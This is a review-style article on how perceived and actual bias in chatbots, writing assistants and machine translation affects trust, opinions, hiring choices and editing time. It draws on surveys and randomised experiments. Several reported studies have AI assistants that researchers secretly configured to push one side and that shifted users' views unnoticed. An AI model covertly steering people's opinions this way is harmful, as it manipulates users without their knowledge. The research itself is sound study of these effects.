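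The link between perceived bias and trust also varied by region. It was about −0.33 in Italy and Spain, but close to zero both in Britain and the United States and in France, Germany and the Netherlands. Amat-Lefort and colleagues suggest that southern Europeans react more strongly to unfairness because their cultures are less comfortable with uncertainty. This is speculative, because the survey didn't measure people's comfort with uncertainty and the countries differ in many other ways.

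Everyone answered only once, so the direction of the effect is an assumption. Seeing bias may reduce trust, or people who already trust a chatbot may overlook its bias. The analysis included only people who had used chatbots for emotional support, so it left out anyone who had avoided them from the start because of bias. This could make the link look weaker than it is.

### What 25 interviews found

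Gaba and colleagues asked participants to rate ChatGPT's performance and morality before and after the interview. Participants who knew more about bias trusted it less on both, while those with more experience of AI in general trusted it more. A survey that measured only how much people know about AI could mix these two kinds of knowledge and find no relationship with trust.

Only four participants had a low level of knowledge about bias, so the result for this factor is based on a small comparison. The levels also depended partly on whether people had encountered biased answers, so the less trusting participants may have been reacting to bad experiences more than to anything they had learned.

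Men gave the highest trust ratings. Despite their criticisms, the non-binary and transgender participants trusted ChatGPT's performance more than women did.

Trust fell after the interviews, which averaged 65 minutes and dealt largely with bias and errors. It fell mostly among the 12 people with a medium knowledge of bias and hardly changed among those who knew very little or a great deal. Gaba and colleagues suggest that the middle group knew enough to recognise bias but not enough to put it in context. They don't claim that thinking about bias caused the fall, since participants may have given the answers they thought the interviewers wanted. Researchers could separate these explanations by interviewing a second group about something harmless, such as ChatGPT's spelling, and checking whether trust falls there too.

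### Trust depends on the task

The interviewers also described two situations in which a mistake would be serious. In one, a doctor was unsure of a diagnosis, and 17 of the 25 participants were reluctant to recommend ChatGPT, citing the danger of errors and its inability to examine a patient. In the other, participants could use one source of information in a quiz show with money at stake. Thirteen preferred search engines, books or online communities, mostly because they could check the answers, and six chose ChatGPT, several of them for its speed. Most of these reasons concern accuracy and convenience, so even people who know about bias may consider other things when deciding whether to trust a chatbot.

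Enock and Margetts asked each person in their British survey about two of six topics. The table shows how many trusted the accuracy of a chatbot's information at least somewhat.

| Topic | Share who trusted it |
|---|---|
| Public services | 71% |
| Climate change | 70% |
| Legal matters | 69% |
| Health | 67% |
| Elections | 63% |
| Personal relationships | 38% |

Trust in chatbots was only four points lower for elections than for health. The gap should be larger if fear of political bias strongly affected trust. People further to the right were also slightly more likely to trust chatbots on elections, which is surprising because American Republicans see a stronger left-wing slant in chatbots than Democrats do. British conservatives may see less slant than Republicans do, or may see it and still trust the facts chatbots give them.

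People also use AI without trusting it. The American research organisation NORC surveyed 1,090 adults in November 2025 for its *AI Adoption Report* (2026). Half had at least some trust in information from AI, but only 5% had a lot. Among people who used AI every day in their personal lives, 20% had little or no trust in it. The share was about a quarter among weekly users and between 44% and 47% among occasional users, a range given here because the published percentages for that group add up to 103. Weighted by the size of each group, these shares suggest that about one in five American adults use AI but have little or no trust in it, which is nearly a third of all users.

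People can sensibly use a tool they don't fully trust. Someone who asks a chatbot to shorten an email can judge the result by reading it, and users can check facts elsewhere. In the Indonesian survey, 46% of respondents regularly verified what tools such as ChatGPT told them. Of those who did, 48% had asked a digital assistant about a health problem, compared with 20% of those who did not. Caution doesn't seem to have kept them from asking sensitive questions, though people who use assistants a lot may both check more answers and ask more health questions.

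Frequent users are generally more trusting. In Britain, the odds that a weekly user trusted a chatbot's information were between 3.3 and 4.5 times those of other people, depending on the topic. Use may build trust, and people who distrust chatbots may also avoid them. A study that compares people who know about bias with people who don't has to account for how much each group uses AI.

Any comparison of trust between people who know about bias and people who don't also has to allow for education. NORC found that 61% of Americans with a university degree trusted information from AI, compared with 41% of those who had not studied beyond high school. If graduates also know more about bias, their greater trust could hide or even reverse the apparent effect of that knowledge. The numbers below are invented.

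| | Know about bias | Trust if they know | Trust if they don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 graduates | 80 | 60% | 65% |
| 100 non-graduates | 30 | 40% | 45% |

Within each education group, the share of people who trust AI is five percentage points lower among those who know about bias. But across all 200 people, 60 of the 110 who know about bias trust AI (55%), compared with about 45 of the 90 who don't know about it (49%). Researchers who ignored education would wrongly conclude that knowing about bias makes people more trusting. They can avoid this problem by running an experiment in which they randomly choose who is told about bias.

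### What a warning changes

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, ran such an experiment with 2,144 Americans in December 2025 and January 2026. They first looked for beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each participant then discussed one such belief for three rounds with ChatGPT, which was told to argue for the economists' view without making anything up. Afterward, participants again rated their agreement with the original belief from 0 to 4.

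Before the conversation, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of four conditions:

- no information about bias
- a general notice that AI can't be perfectly neutral and that companies try to reduce its biases
- a warning that ChatGPT's training data lean towards the other party
- the same warning with a photograph and facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that linked him to the other party

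ChatGPT reduced agreement with the mistaken belief by an average of 1.20 points among people who had read no warning, 0.93 points among those who had read the shorter partisan warning, and 0.86 points among those who had read the longer one. The longer warning therefore reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28%, with a margin of error from 16% to 40%. Of the people who had read no warning, 34% gave up the belief entirely, compared with 22% of those who had read the longer one.

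The general notice made almost no difference to agreement, with an estimated effect of 0.02 standard deviations, compared with 0.22 for the longer partisan warning. The experiment can't rule out a modest effect of up to about 0.13. The notice was also partly reassuring, because it mentioned the companies' efforts to reduce bias. A blunter notice with an example of a one-sided answer might have made people more sceptical.

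ChatGPT had the same instructions in every condition, so the differences came from what people believed about it. Republicans read that it leaned left, and Democrats read that it leaned right. The statements about Altman were all true, but the researchers picked different ones for each party. Republicans learned that Altman had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had donated to Joe Biden's campaign, while Democrats learned that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. Both parties became more likely to think that ChatGPT was biased against them, and the effect on persuasion did not differ significantly between them. A warning can evidently work whether or not it describes the tool fairly.

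The transcripts suggest that people keep listening to a chatbot even when they think it is biased against them. People who had read the longer warning wrote and argued more, and showed little sign of dismissing ChatGPT's points without engaging with them. The warning had a similar effect whether people had trusted AI a lot or a little beforehand.

Trust changed less than persuasion did. After the longer warning, general trust in chatbots was 0.10 standard deviations lower. At that difference, a randomly chosen unwarned person would be more trusting than a randomly chosen warned person about 53% of the time, instead of the 50% expected by chance. People's willingness to use ChatGPT again to challenge their opinions fell twice as much, by 0.20 standard deviations. Many people apparently discounted what the chatbot told them about economics without changing their general opinion of chatbots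 very much.

These were immediate reactions to one short conversation with GPT-4.1, now an old model. People usually learn about bias in other ways, perhaps from a newspaper article months before they use a chatbot. The effect could fade by then, or it could grow if politicians keep repeating the accusation. DiGiuseppe and Robison expect chatbots to become less persuasive as they are drawn further into party politics.

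Being open about a tool's faults could also increase trust, if users take it as a sign of honesty. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) cites research in which explaining how a system works made people trust it more. Some participants in Gaba and colleagues' interviews wanted ChatGPT to be more open about its sources. But explaining how a chatbot works is different from admitting that it favours one side. The general notice in the American experiment came closer to such an admission, and it did not change how persuasive ChatGPT was.

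### Well-placed and misplaced distrust

Lower trust is good only if people had been trusting a tool too much. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* argues that trust should match how well a system performs in a given context. People who trust a system too much accept its mistakes without checking, while those who trust it too little avoid a system that is better than they think.

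Ana, the hypothetical surgeon in Lisbon, is right to doubt a translator's choice of "he" for a colleague whose gender the original text doesn't mention. Her distrust would be misplaced if it also led her to ignore the tool's correct translation of a drug's side effects, since a gender default is weak evidence of how well a translator handles medical vocabulary. The Calgary students' reluctance to let AI choose job applicants is easier to defend, because most of the models in *When the Top Answer Decides* favoured one sex and rejected applicants usually can't check why they were turned down.

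A general loss of trust can protect people from biased answers, but it also makes them reject some sound ones. Suppose a chatbot gives 90 sound answers and 10 biased ones, and a user accepts 80% of each. A warning then makes her 28% less likely to accept each answer.

| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Sound answers accepted | 72 | 52 |
| Biased answers accepted | 8 | 6 |

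She avoids about two biased answers but rejects an additional 20 sound ones. This would be worthwhile only if accepting a biased answer did more than nine times as much damage as rejecting a sound one. She is also no better at telling the two kinds apart, because she still accepts both at the same rate. A warning that identified which answers to doubt, such as those that give a gender to an unnamed nurse, could reduce the 8 biased answers accepted without much affecting the 72 sound ones.

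In the American experiment, the warnings led people to keep beliefs that most economists consider wrong. This looks like misplaced distrust, because ChatGPT was instructed to be truthful and the warning gave no reason to think its particular arguments were false. The case is less clear for some of the supposed misconceptions, such as the belief that the government should cut spending in hard times, as a household does. That belief is partly a judgement about what governments ought to do, and a conservative might reasonably resist a chatbot that treats it as an error.

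People who argue back against a chatbot are harder to correct, but the same resistance would be useful if the chatbot were trying to mislead them. DiGiuseppe and Robison note that language models can also spread convenient falsehoods and persuade people to believe conspiracy theories.

To find out whether a warning helps people judge which answers to trust, researchers need to measure how often people accept sound answers and how often they accept biased ones. DiGiuseppe and Robison had ChatGPT argue only for the economists' side, so they could measure resistance only to arguments that were meant to be sound. A follow-up could have the chatbot defend the misconception in half of the conversations. If the warning improved people's judgement, it would increase their resistance to the bad arguments more than to the good ones.

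## Can surveys show that biased output does real harm?

Surveys can show that biased output insulted people or wasted their time, but they can't show harm that nobody noticed. Experiments can detect some of that harm. Researchers have timed people as they corrected biased translations, and have given randomly chosen people biased writing assistants, chatbots and hiring advice. The bias took up people's time and changed their opinions and decisions, and many of the people affected didn't notice it.

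### What users can tell researchers

Some harms consist largely of how a person feels about the way a tool treats them, and that person is the best source of evidence about those harms. ChatGPT replaced an androgynous name with a woman's name for one of Gaba and colleagues' participants. An auditor could count such replacements, but only the participant could say whether they were hurtful or merely annoying.

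Surveys can also ask what people did after seeing biased output, such as correcting the text, complaining or giving up on the tool. These answers are more useful than predictions of what people would do. In a survey by Holtermann and colleagues, many Americans said they would avoid a voice chatbot that inferred their gender, but some of them might use it anyway if it were convenient.

People are less reliable when they report what caused a bad experience. In *The Future of AI-Assisted Writing* (2023), several participants reported biased or sensitive suggestions from two writing tools, although the researchers saw no evidence of bias. The researchers suspect that news about AI bias influenced the answers, since many participants worked or studied in related fields. One participant got suggestions mostly about academic work, including a long tirade from a graduate student. Those suggestions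 were poor service, but they would be evidence of bias only if the tool gave them to some kinds of user more than others.

### What users cannot know

People can't report bias they didn't notice. Hossain and colleagues gave students a biased career assistant, and none of the students noticed anything unusual, so a survey of them would have found no harm.

Biased output may also harm someone who never used the tool. A job applicant may not know that a recruiter rejected them on a chatbot's advice. A female physicist may never see the translated web page that refers to her as a man. A survey of users would reach the recruiter and the owner of the web page, who have less reason to complain.

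Even a user who notices the bias doesn't know what would have happened without it. Suppose Ana, the hypothetical surgeon in Lisbon, spends 20 minutes correcting a machine translation of her biography. The harm is a difference between two times:

harm = time spent with the bias − time she would have spent without it

Ana spent 20 minutes correcting the translation. If an unbiased translation would have needed 12 minutes of other corrections, the bias added 8 minutes. Ana can't work this out herself because she doesn't know how long the unbiased version would have taken. Researchers can estimate that time by having people correct the same text as if it were about a man.

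### The cost of correcting a translation

In *What the Harm?*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024) made this comparison with 88 people. Only 24 of the 105 papers they had reviewed on gender in machine translation involved people in assessing bias, mostly as judges of the output and rarely as users it might harm.

The participants corrected sentences that Google Translate had translated from English into Italian, Spanish or German. They were told whether to use feminine or masculine forms and asked to make only essential changes. Most of the sentences came from Wikipedia biographies and the rest from TED talks. Some English sentences indicated the person's gender with "she" or "he", while others, such as one about someone who worked as an assistant professor, did not specify it.

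The researchers used a within-person design. Each person corrected about 30 sentences, half into feminine forms and half into masculine ones, so a slow typist would slow down both versions. Some people started with the feminine sentences and others with the masculine ones, so that tiredness and practice would affect both equally. Different people corrected the feminine and masculine versions of each translation, because a second attempt by the same person would have been quicker. Every translation still appeared in both versions, so a difficult sentence couldn't count against only one gender.

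The table shows the totals for each set of 250 sentences. The English stated the person's gender only in the first set.

| Sentences and participants | Time: feminine | Time: masculine | Edits per 100 words: feminine | Edits per 100 words: masculine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian biographies, gender stated, professionals | 2 h 58 min | 2 h 11 min | 8.2 | 5.2 |
| Italian talks, professionals | 2 h 33 min | 1 h 27 min | 8.1 | 3.2 |
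| Italian biographies, professionals | 2 h 38 min | 57 min | 16.5 | 5.5 |
| Spanish biographies, professionals | 2 h 13 min | 1 h 13 min | 14.9 | 5.8 |
| German biographies, professionals | 2 h 12 min | 30 min | 15.6 | 2.5 |
| Italian biographies, high-school students | 2 h 8 min | 29 min | 13.2 | 1.8 |
| Average | 2 h 27 min | 1 h 8 min | 12.7 | 4.0 |

The paper prints 5.5 for masculine edits in German, but its averages and percentages only work with 2.5.

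On average, the feminine versions took 2.2 times as long and needed 3.2 times as many edits. (The figure in the paper's summary is four times as many edits, which is higher than its own averages give.) People changed 221 of the 250 sentences to make them feminine and only 64 to make them masculine, so most of Google's translations were ready to use if the person was a man.

The time ratio is probably a little too high. Savoldi and colleagues counted an unchanged sentence as taking no time, although a translator has to read it to know that it needs no change. This mainly understates the time for the masculine versions, most of which needed no editing. If reading an unchanged sentence took five seconds, the feminine versions would take about 1.8 times as long as the masculine ones.

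The bias gave the students and the professionals about the same amount of extra work. On the same set of Italian biographies, feminine forms took each group about 100 minutes longer than masculine ones. That was a 330% increase for the students and 178% for the professionals. The students' percentage was higher because they ignored most of the translations' other faults, so the extra time was added to a smaller total.

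The extra work also has a price. Savoldi and colleagues assumed a basic rate of 9 cents a word for translating into Italian. Under one common scheme, correcting machine output earns 35% of that rate if there are fewer than 10 edits per 100 words, and 40% if there are between 10 and 20. For an average set of 5,629 words, the client would pay:

masculine: 5,629 × €0.09 × 0.35 ≈ €177

feminine: 5,629 × €0.09 × 0.40 ≈ €203

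The feminine version costs 14% more, but this difference depends heavily on the cut-off. The feminine version averaged 10.9 edits per 100 words in the three professional Italian sets, and one fewer would have made the prices equal. Under a flat rate per word, the client would pay the same for both versions and the translator would do the extra work unpaid.

### Why a bias score is a poor substitute

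Savoldi and colleagues also checked whether a standard bias score tracked the extra work. BLEU, a common measure of translation quality, scores a translation by how much of its wording matches a reference translation. Researchers can score the output against a feminine reference and a masculine one, and use the difference as the bias score.

That difference had a correlation of only −0.19 with the extra edits and −0.18 with the extra time. Squaring −0.19 gives about 0.04, so the score accounts for roughly 4% of the variation in extra editing between sentences. A developer who used BLEU to find the sentences that cause women the most work would often pick the wrong ones. BLEU could still correctly show that a system serves women worse overall, because an average can be accurate even when the scores for individual sentences are not.

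### What the corrections leave out

The study doesn't show how much time a typical user loses to bias. Savoldi and colleagues chose sentences that require a gender. These are common in biographies and CVs, but an email about a late parcel may contain none. They tested only Google Translate, and 74 of the 88 participants were professional translators. They also left out non-binary forms, because people's familiarity with these varies so much that it would have affected the times.

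The instructions also made gender impossible to overlook. An ordinary user can miss a wrong masculine form and publish a biography that describes a woman as a man. By the study's measure, that user has suffered no harm, because they spent no time correcting the error.

No one seems to have repeated the correction timings with a newer system, but later audits suggest that the underlying problem remains. *ConGA* (2026) tested two other systems, one of them based on a large language model, on English-to-Italian translation. Both used masculine forms too often and feminine forms too rarely, especially when the English left the gender open. *FairTranslate* (2025) tested four language models on English sentences that each had a male, a female and a gender-inclusive version. All four translated the male version into French best and the inclusive one worst. More detailed instructions improved the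 inclusive translations but made the others slightly worse.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Someone whose opinion changes may not know why, so asking them is a poor way to find out whether a chatbot changed it. Researchers can test this with an experiment in which they randomly choose who gets the biased tool. The other participants show roughly what would have happened without it.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. One third wrote alone. The others had an assistant based on GPT-3, which suggested how to continue their text whenever they paused. The researchers had secretly configured it to argue that social media is good or, for another group, that it is bad.

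People who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side as those who wrote alone. Laziness explains part of this, because the effect was largest among people who finished quickly. But people who took four to six minutes also moved towards the assistant's view, and participants wrote an average of 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves.

The assistant also affected what people said they believed. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had written with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The shift was 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical assistant produced a similar shift in the opposite direction.

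Most people did not notice that their assistant's suggestions were unbalanced. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant noticed, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it. More than half of those who disagreed still called the suggestions balanced and reasonable, and only about a fifth thought the assistant had influenced their argument.

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others later tested more contentious subjects, including the death penalty and voting by felons, in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. People who used a biased assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. About three-quarters called the suggestions reasonable and balanced.

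One concern with the first study was that it measured opinions only after people had written their posts. For their second experiment, with 1,097 people, Williams-Ceci and colleagues recorded opinions weeks beforehand, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. This let them compare each person's later answer with an earlier one.

Warning people about the bias, either before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift in their opinions, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*. A disclaimer like the one under ChatGPT's answers, which says that it can make mistakes, did not reduce it either.

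These results seem to conflict with DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, in which a partisan warning made ChatGPT less persuasive. But in that experiment the chatbot argued with people openly, so they could prepare to resist it, whereas a suggestion that finishes someone's sentence may not feel like an argument.

The way people write with an assistant may also explain why warnings fail. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes how writers stop searching their memories for ideas and instead judge and develop the ones the assistant offers. A writer who rejects a suggestion about the death penalty has still spent time thinking about that argument instead of another. This fits Scientific American's report that even people who used none of the suggested text moved towards the assistant's position.

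An assistant can also affect how people describe their own culture. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) cites research in which Indian authors who wrote with AI described Indian festivals and foods in more generic or exotic terms. An audit of the assistant alone would miss this harm, because the harm appears in text that the users wrote and approved.

### Recognising the bias and following it anyway

The experiment by Fisher and colleagues with partisan chatbots suggests that people who spot a chatbot's bias can't simply ignore it.

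After discussing a topic that liberals usually support, both Democrats and Republicans moved to the right if their chatbot was conservative. Their odds of a more conservative shift were about four times those of people with a neutral chatbot. Chatbots biased toward a participant's own politics often made no measurable difference, perhaps because the participant already agreed or because the neutral chatbot had also changed people's views.

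The chatbots also affected decisions. In the budget task, participants divided money among four services. The table shows the average percentage-point change in each service's share after the chatbot's advice.

| Service | Democrats with a conservative chatbot | Republicans with a liberal chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
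| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

About half of the participants asked for the chatbot's opinion during this task. The biased and neutral chatbots used similar persuasion techniques, such as appeals to values, but emphasised different things. The conservative chatbot talked more about citizens' safety, and the liberal one more about fairness. Someone checking each sentence for false claims might have found none.

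People who recognised the bias moved towards the chatbot's views about as much as those who didn't. This is weaker evidence than the main result because the study randomised who got a biased chatbot, but not who recognised the bias. The sample may also have been too small to show that recognising the bias gave modest protection. Some people may have recognised it only when the final questionnaire asked about it, which was too late to help.

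People who said they knew more about AI than most were sometimes less affected. This was clearest among Democrats discussing topics that conservatives support, and the other results were mixed. Knowledge could protect people, but those who reported more of it may also differ in education or confidence.

### Beliefs about women's ages

*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Srinivasa Desikan, 2025) reports that online images and text present women as younger than men, although official statistics show that women and men in the American workforce are about the same age. A tool that repeats this stereotype therefore can't be defended on the grounds that it reflects society.

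In the experiment, 459 Americans searched for pictures on Google. One group looked for images of people in various jobs, uploaded one for each job and estimated the average age of people who do it. The other group searched for things like apples and guitars before making similar estimates. Compared with the second group, people who had uploaded a woman guessed 1.75 years younger, and people who had uploaded a man guessed 0.64 years older. These figures imply a gap of about 2.4 years between the estimates that followed uploads of women and of men, which is hard to reconcile with the 5.5 years the paper reports when it compares them directly.

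People were randomly assigned to search for job images, but they chose the images themselves. Someone who already imagined librarians as young women could have chosen a picture to match. Guilbeault and colleagues partly allowed for this by comparing them with a group that had seen no job images. That group guessed that workers in jobs they associated with women were 2.15 years younger than workers in jobs they associated with men. Among people who had searched for job images, the gap was 0.84 years wider. The extra 0.84 years is a better guide to what the search itself added.

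People also preferred to hire younger workers for jobs they associated with women. But this finding comes from the group that had not seen job images, so it shows a correlation between associating a job with women and preferring younger workers for it. It does not show that Google created the preference.

The experiment used a search engine. In June 2024, Guilbeault and colleagues audited a chatbot by having GPT-4o mini write almost 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations. When the prompt had a woman's name, the fictional applicant was 1.6 years younger and had about 0.9 years less experience than when it had a man's name.

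The model then scored the résumés from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, and each year of age raised men's scores by about 0.04 points more than women's. A 20-year age difference would therefore give a man an extra advantage of only 0.8 points. Young women scored higher than young men. Women could still lose jobs over a small difference if an employer interviewed only the top few applicants, but no employer used these scores, so the audit doesn't show that this happened.

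### When people follow biased hiring advice

Employers often say that a human makes the final decision. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) mentions a survey in which 80% of organisations that used AI hiring tools said they didn't reject applicants without human review. Human review would protect applicants from a tool's bias only if the reviewers corrected it.

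Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested this in *No Thoughts Just AI* with 528 people and simulated AI advice. They studied race, so the results are only indirectly relevant to gender, religion and politics. In each round, participants had four minutes to pick three of five applicants for a job. Two were white men and two were men from one other racial group, all about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unsuitable, and the researchers discarded rounds in which people chose him. In the remaining rounds, participants had therefore picked two men from one group and one from the other.

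The table gives the results for well-paid jobs.

| AI advice | Advice favouring white applicants | People choosing mostly white applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately favours white applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately favours the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Recommends only white applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Recommends only the other group | 0% | 9% |

People treated the groups almost equally when they got no biased advice. They copied moderately biased advice almost exactly, and resisted a little only when the advice was completely one-sided.

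A low opinion of the advice gave people limited protection against its influence. Those who rated its quality as poor still became about 45 percentage points less likely to choose mostly white applicants when it recommended only the other group. Among those who called the advice unimportant, extreme advice changed choices by about 4 points when it matched common racial stereotypes and by 49 points when it contradicted them. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people find a familiar prejudice easier to recognise and resist.

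The researchers also had some participants take an implicit association test before choosing. This test measures how quickly people connect racial groups with words or pictures about status. Those who took it first were up to 13% more likely to choose applicants who didn't fit the stereotype for the job. The order of the tasks had a significant effect overall, but none of the individual comparisons was significant, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. In an earlier hiring experiment, which Wilson and colleagues cite, people relied less on recommendations when they noticed that the recommendations were biased.

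The participants had some reason to follow the advice, because the qualified men were so similar that a recommendation was a convenient way to break a tie. Recruiters with more time and clearer differences between applicants might resist the advice more. But an applicant who loses every tie because of his race has been treated unfairly, even if each recruiter had a sensible reason for trusting the tool.

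*AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, the researchers' Brookings piece on the experiment, argues that rules requiring a human in the process don't go far enough. Most participants rated the advice as fair or good, so a survey of them would have supported the opposite conclusion.

### Would this happen in ordinary use?

Most of these experiments used far more bias than a typical product has. When Jakesch and colleagues checked complete sentences suggested by their assistant, 86% supported the side it had been told to take and 8% were balanced. At most 6% therefore supported the other side, a gap of at least 80 percentage points. If an ordinary assistant had a gap of 10 points, and the effect on opinions shrank in proportion, the share of people who changed their answer would fall from about 10 in 100 to little more than 1 in 100.

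To have the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, researchers would need about 21,000 people in each group. An experiment of normal size would probably miss it. Yet among a million users, the same effect would change the answers of about 12,500 people. The calculation is only illustrative, because nobody has shown that the effect shrinks in proportion to the bias.

Effects may also fade. Fisher and colleagues measured opinions immediately after conversations that averaged five messages. *When Stereotypes GTG* notes that showing people examples that contradict a stereotype can briefly reduce their unconscious bias, but that such attitudes are hard to change permanently. The influence of a few stereotyped stories might wear off too. Several of the experiments also chose subjects on which people were likely to have weakly held opinions, which are easier to change. A chatbot would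 probably affect a person's view of abortion less than their view of covenant marriage.

Repeated use could have the opposite effect. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether sets of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI's answer. When the AI disagreed with them, they changed their answer about a third of the time. After enough rounds, their first judgements also became more biased. Judging faces is very different from forming a political opinion, but the experiment shows that bias can build up through repeated exposure.

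The effects on opinion are not unusually small for psychology. *Artificial Intelligence Is Stereotypically Linked More with Socially Dominant Groups* cites a review that puts the typical published effect at a correlation of 0.13 to 0.19, and perhaps only 0.10 after allowing for journals' preference for striking results. The effect of 0.22 standard deviations in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment corresponds to a correlation of about 0.11. The same article argues that small biases can have large effects when they are repeated in billions of conversations.

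Naaman, who worked on both studies of writing assistants, told Science News that changing the votes of 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could decide an American election. For a chatbot to do this, its slant would have to push enough people in one direction, and the effect would have to last until election day and change how they vote. Biased media can change votes. Fisher and colleagues cite an estimate that the arrival of Fox News led 3% to 8% of its viewers to vote Republican. Researchers would need similar evidence from real elections to show that a chatbot had changed votes.

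### Which evidence fits which harm

Records of outcomes, such as hiring decisions and election results, show what happened to people outside an experiment. They rarely show the cause by themselves, since an employer that adopts a chatbot may change its recruitment in other ways at the same time. The table matches each harm with the evidence most likely to reveal it.

| Harm | Most useful evidence | What researchers could do |
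|---|---|---|
| A user feels insulted or misdescribed | Survey | Ask what the tool wrote and how the user felt about it |
| A user gives up on a tool because of bias | Survey and records | Ask former users why they left, and check when they stopped |
| A tool stereotypes a group or leaves it out | Audit | Count how the group appears in many outputs |
| Women spend longer correcting translations | Experiment | Time people correcting the same text into feminine and masculine forms |
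| Readers come to believe a stereotype | Experiment | Randomly assign biased or balanced text and measure beliefs weeks later |
| A chatbot changes people's political opinions | Experiment | Compare users of slanted and neutral versions |
| A chatbot changes votes | Records and experiment | Compare real voting among people who had different versions |
| An applicant loses a job because of biased advice | Records and audit | Compare hiring decisions with the tool's advice, and test the tool on matched résumés |
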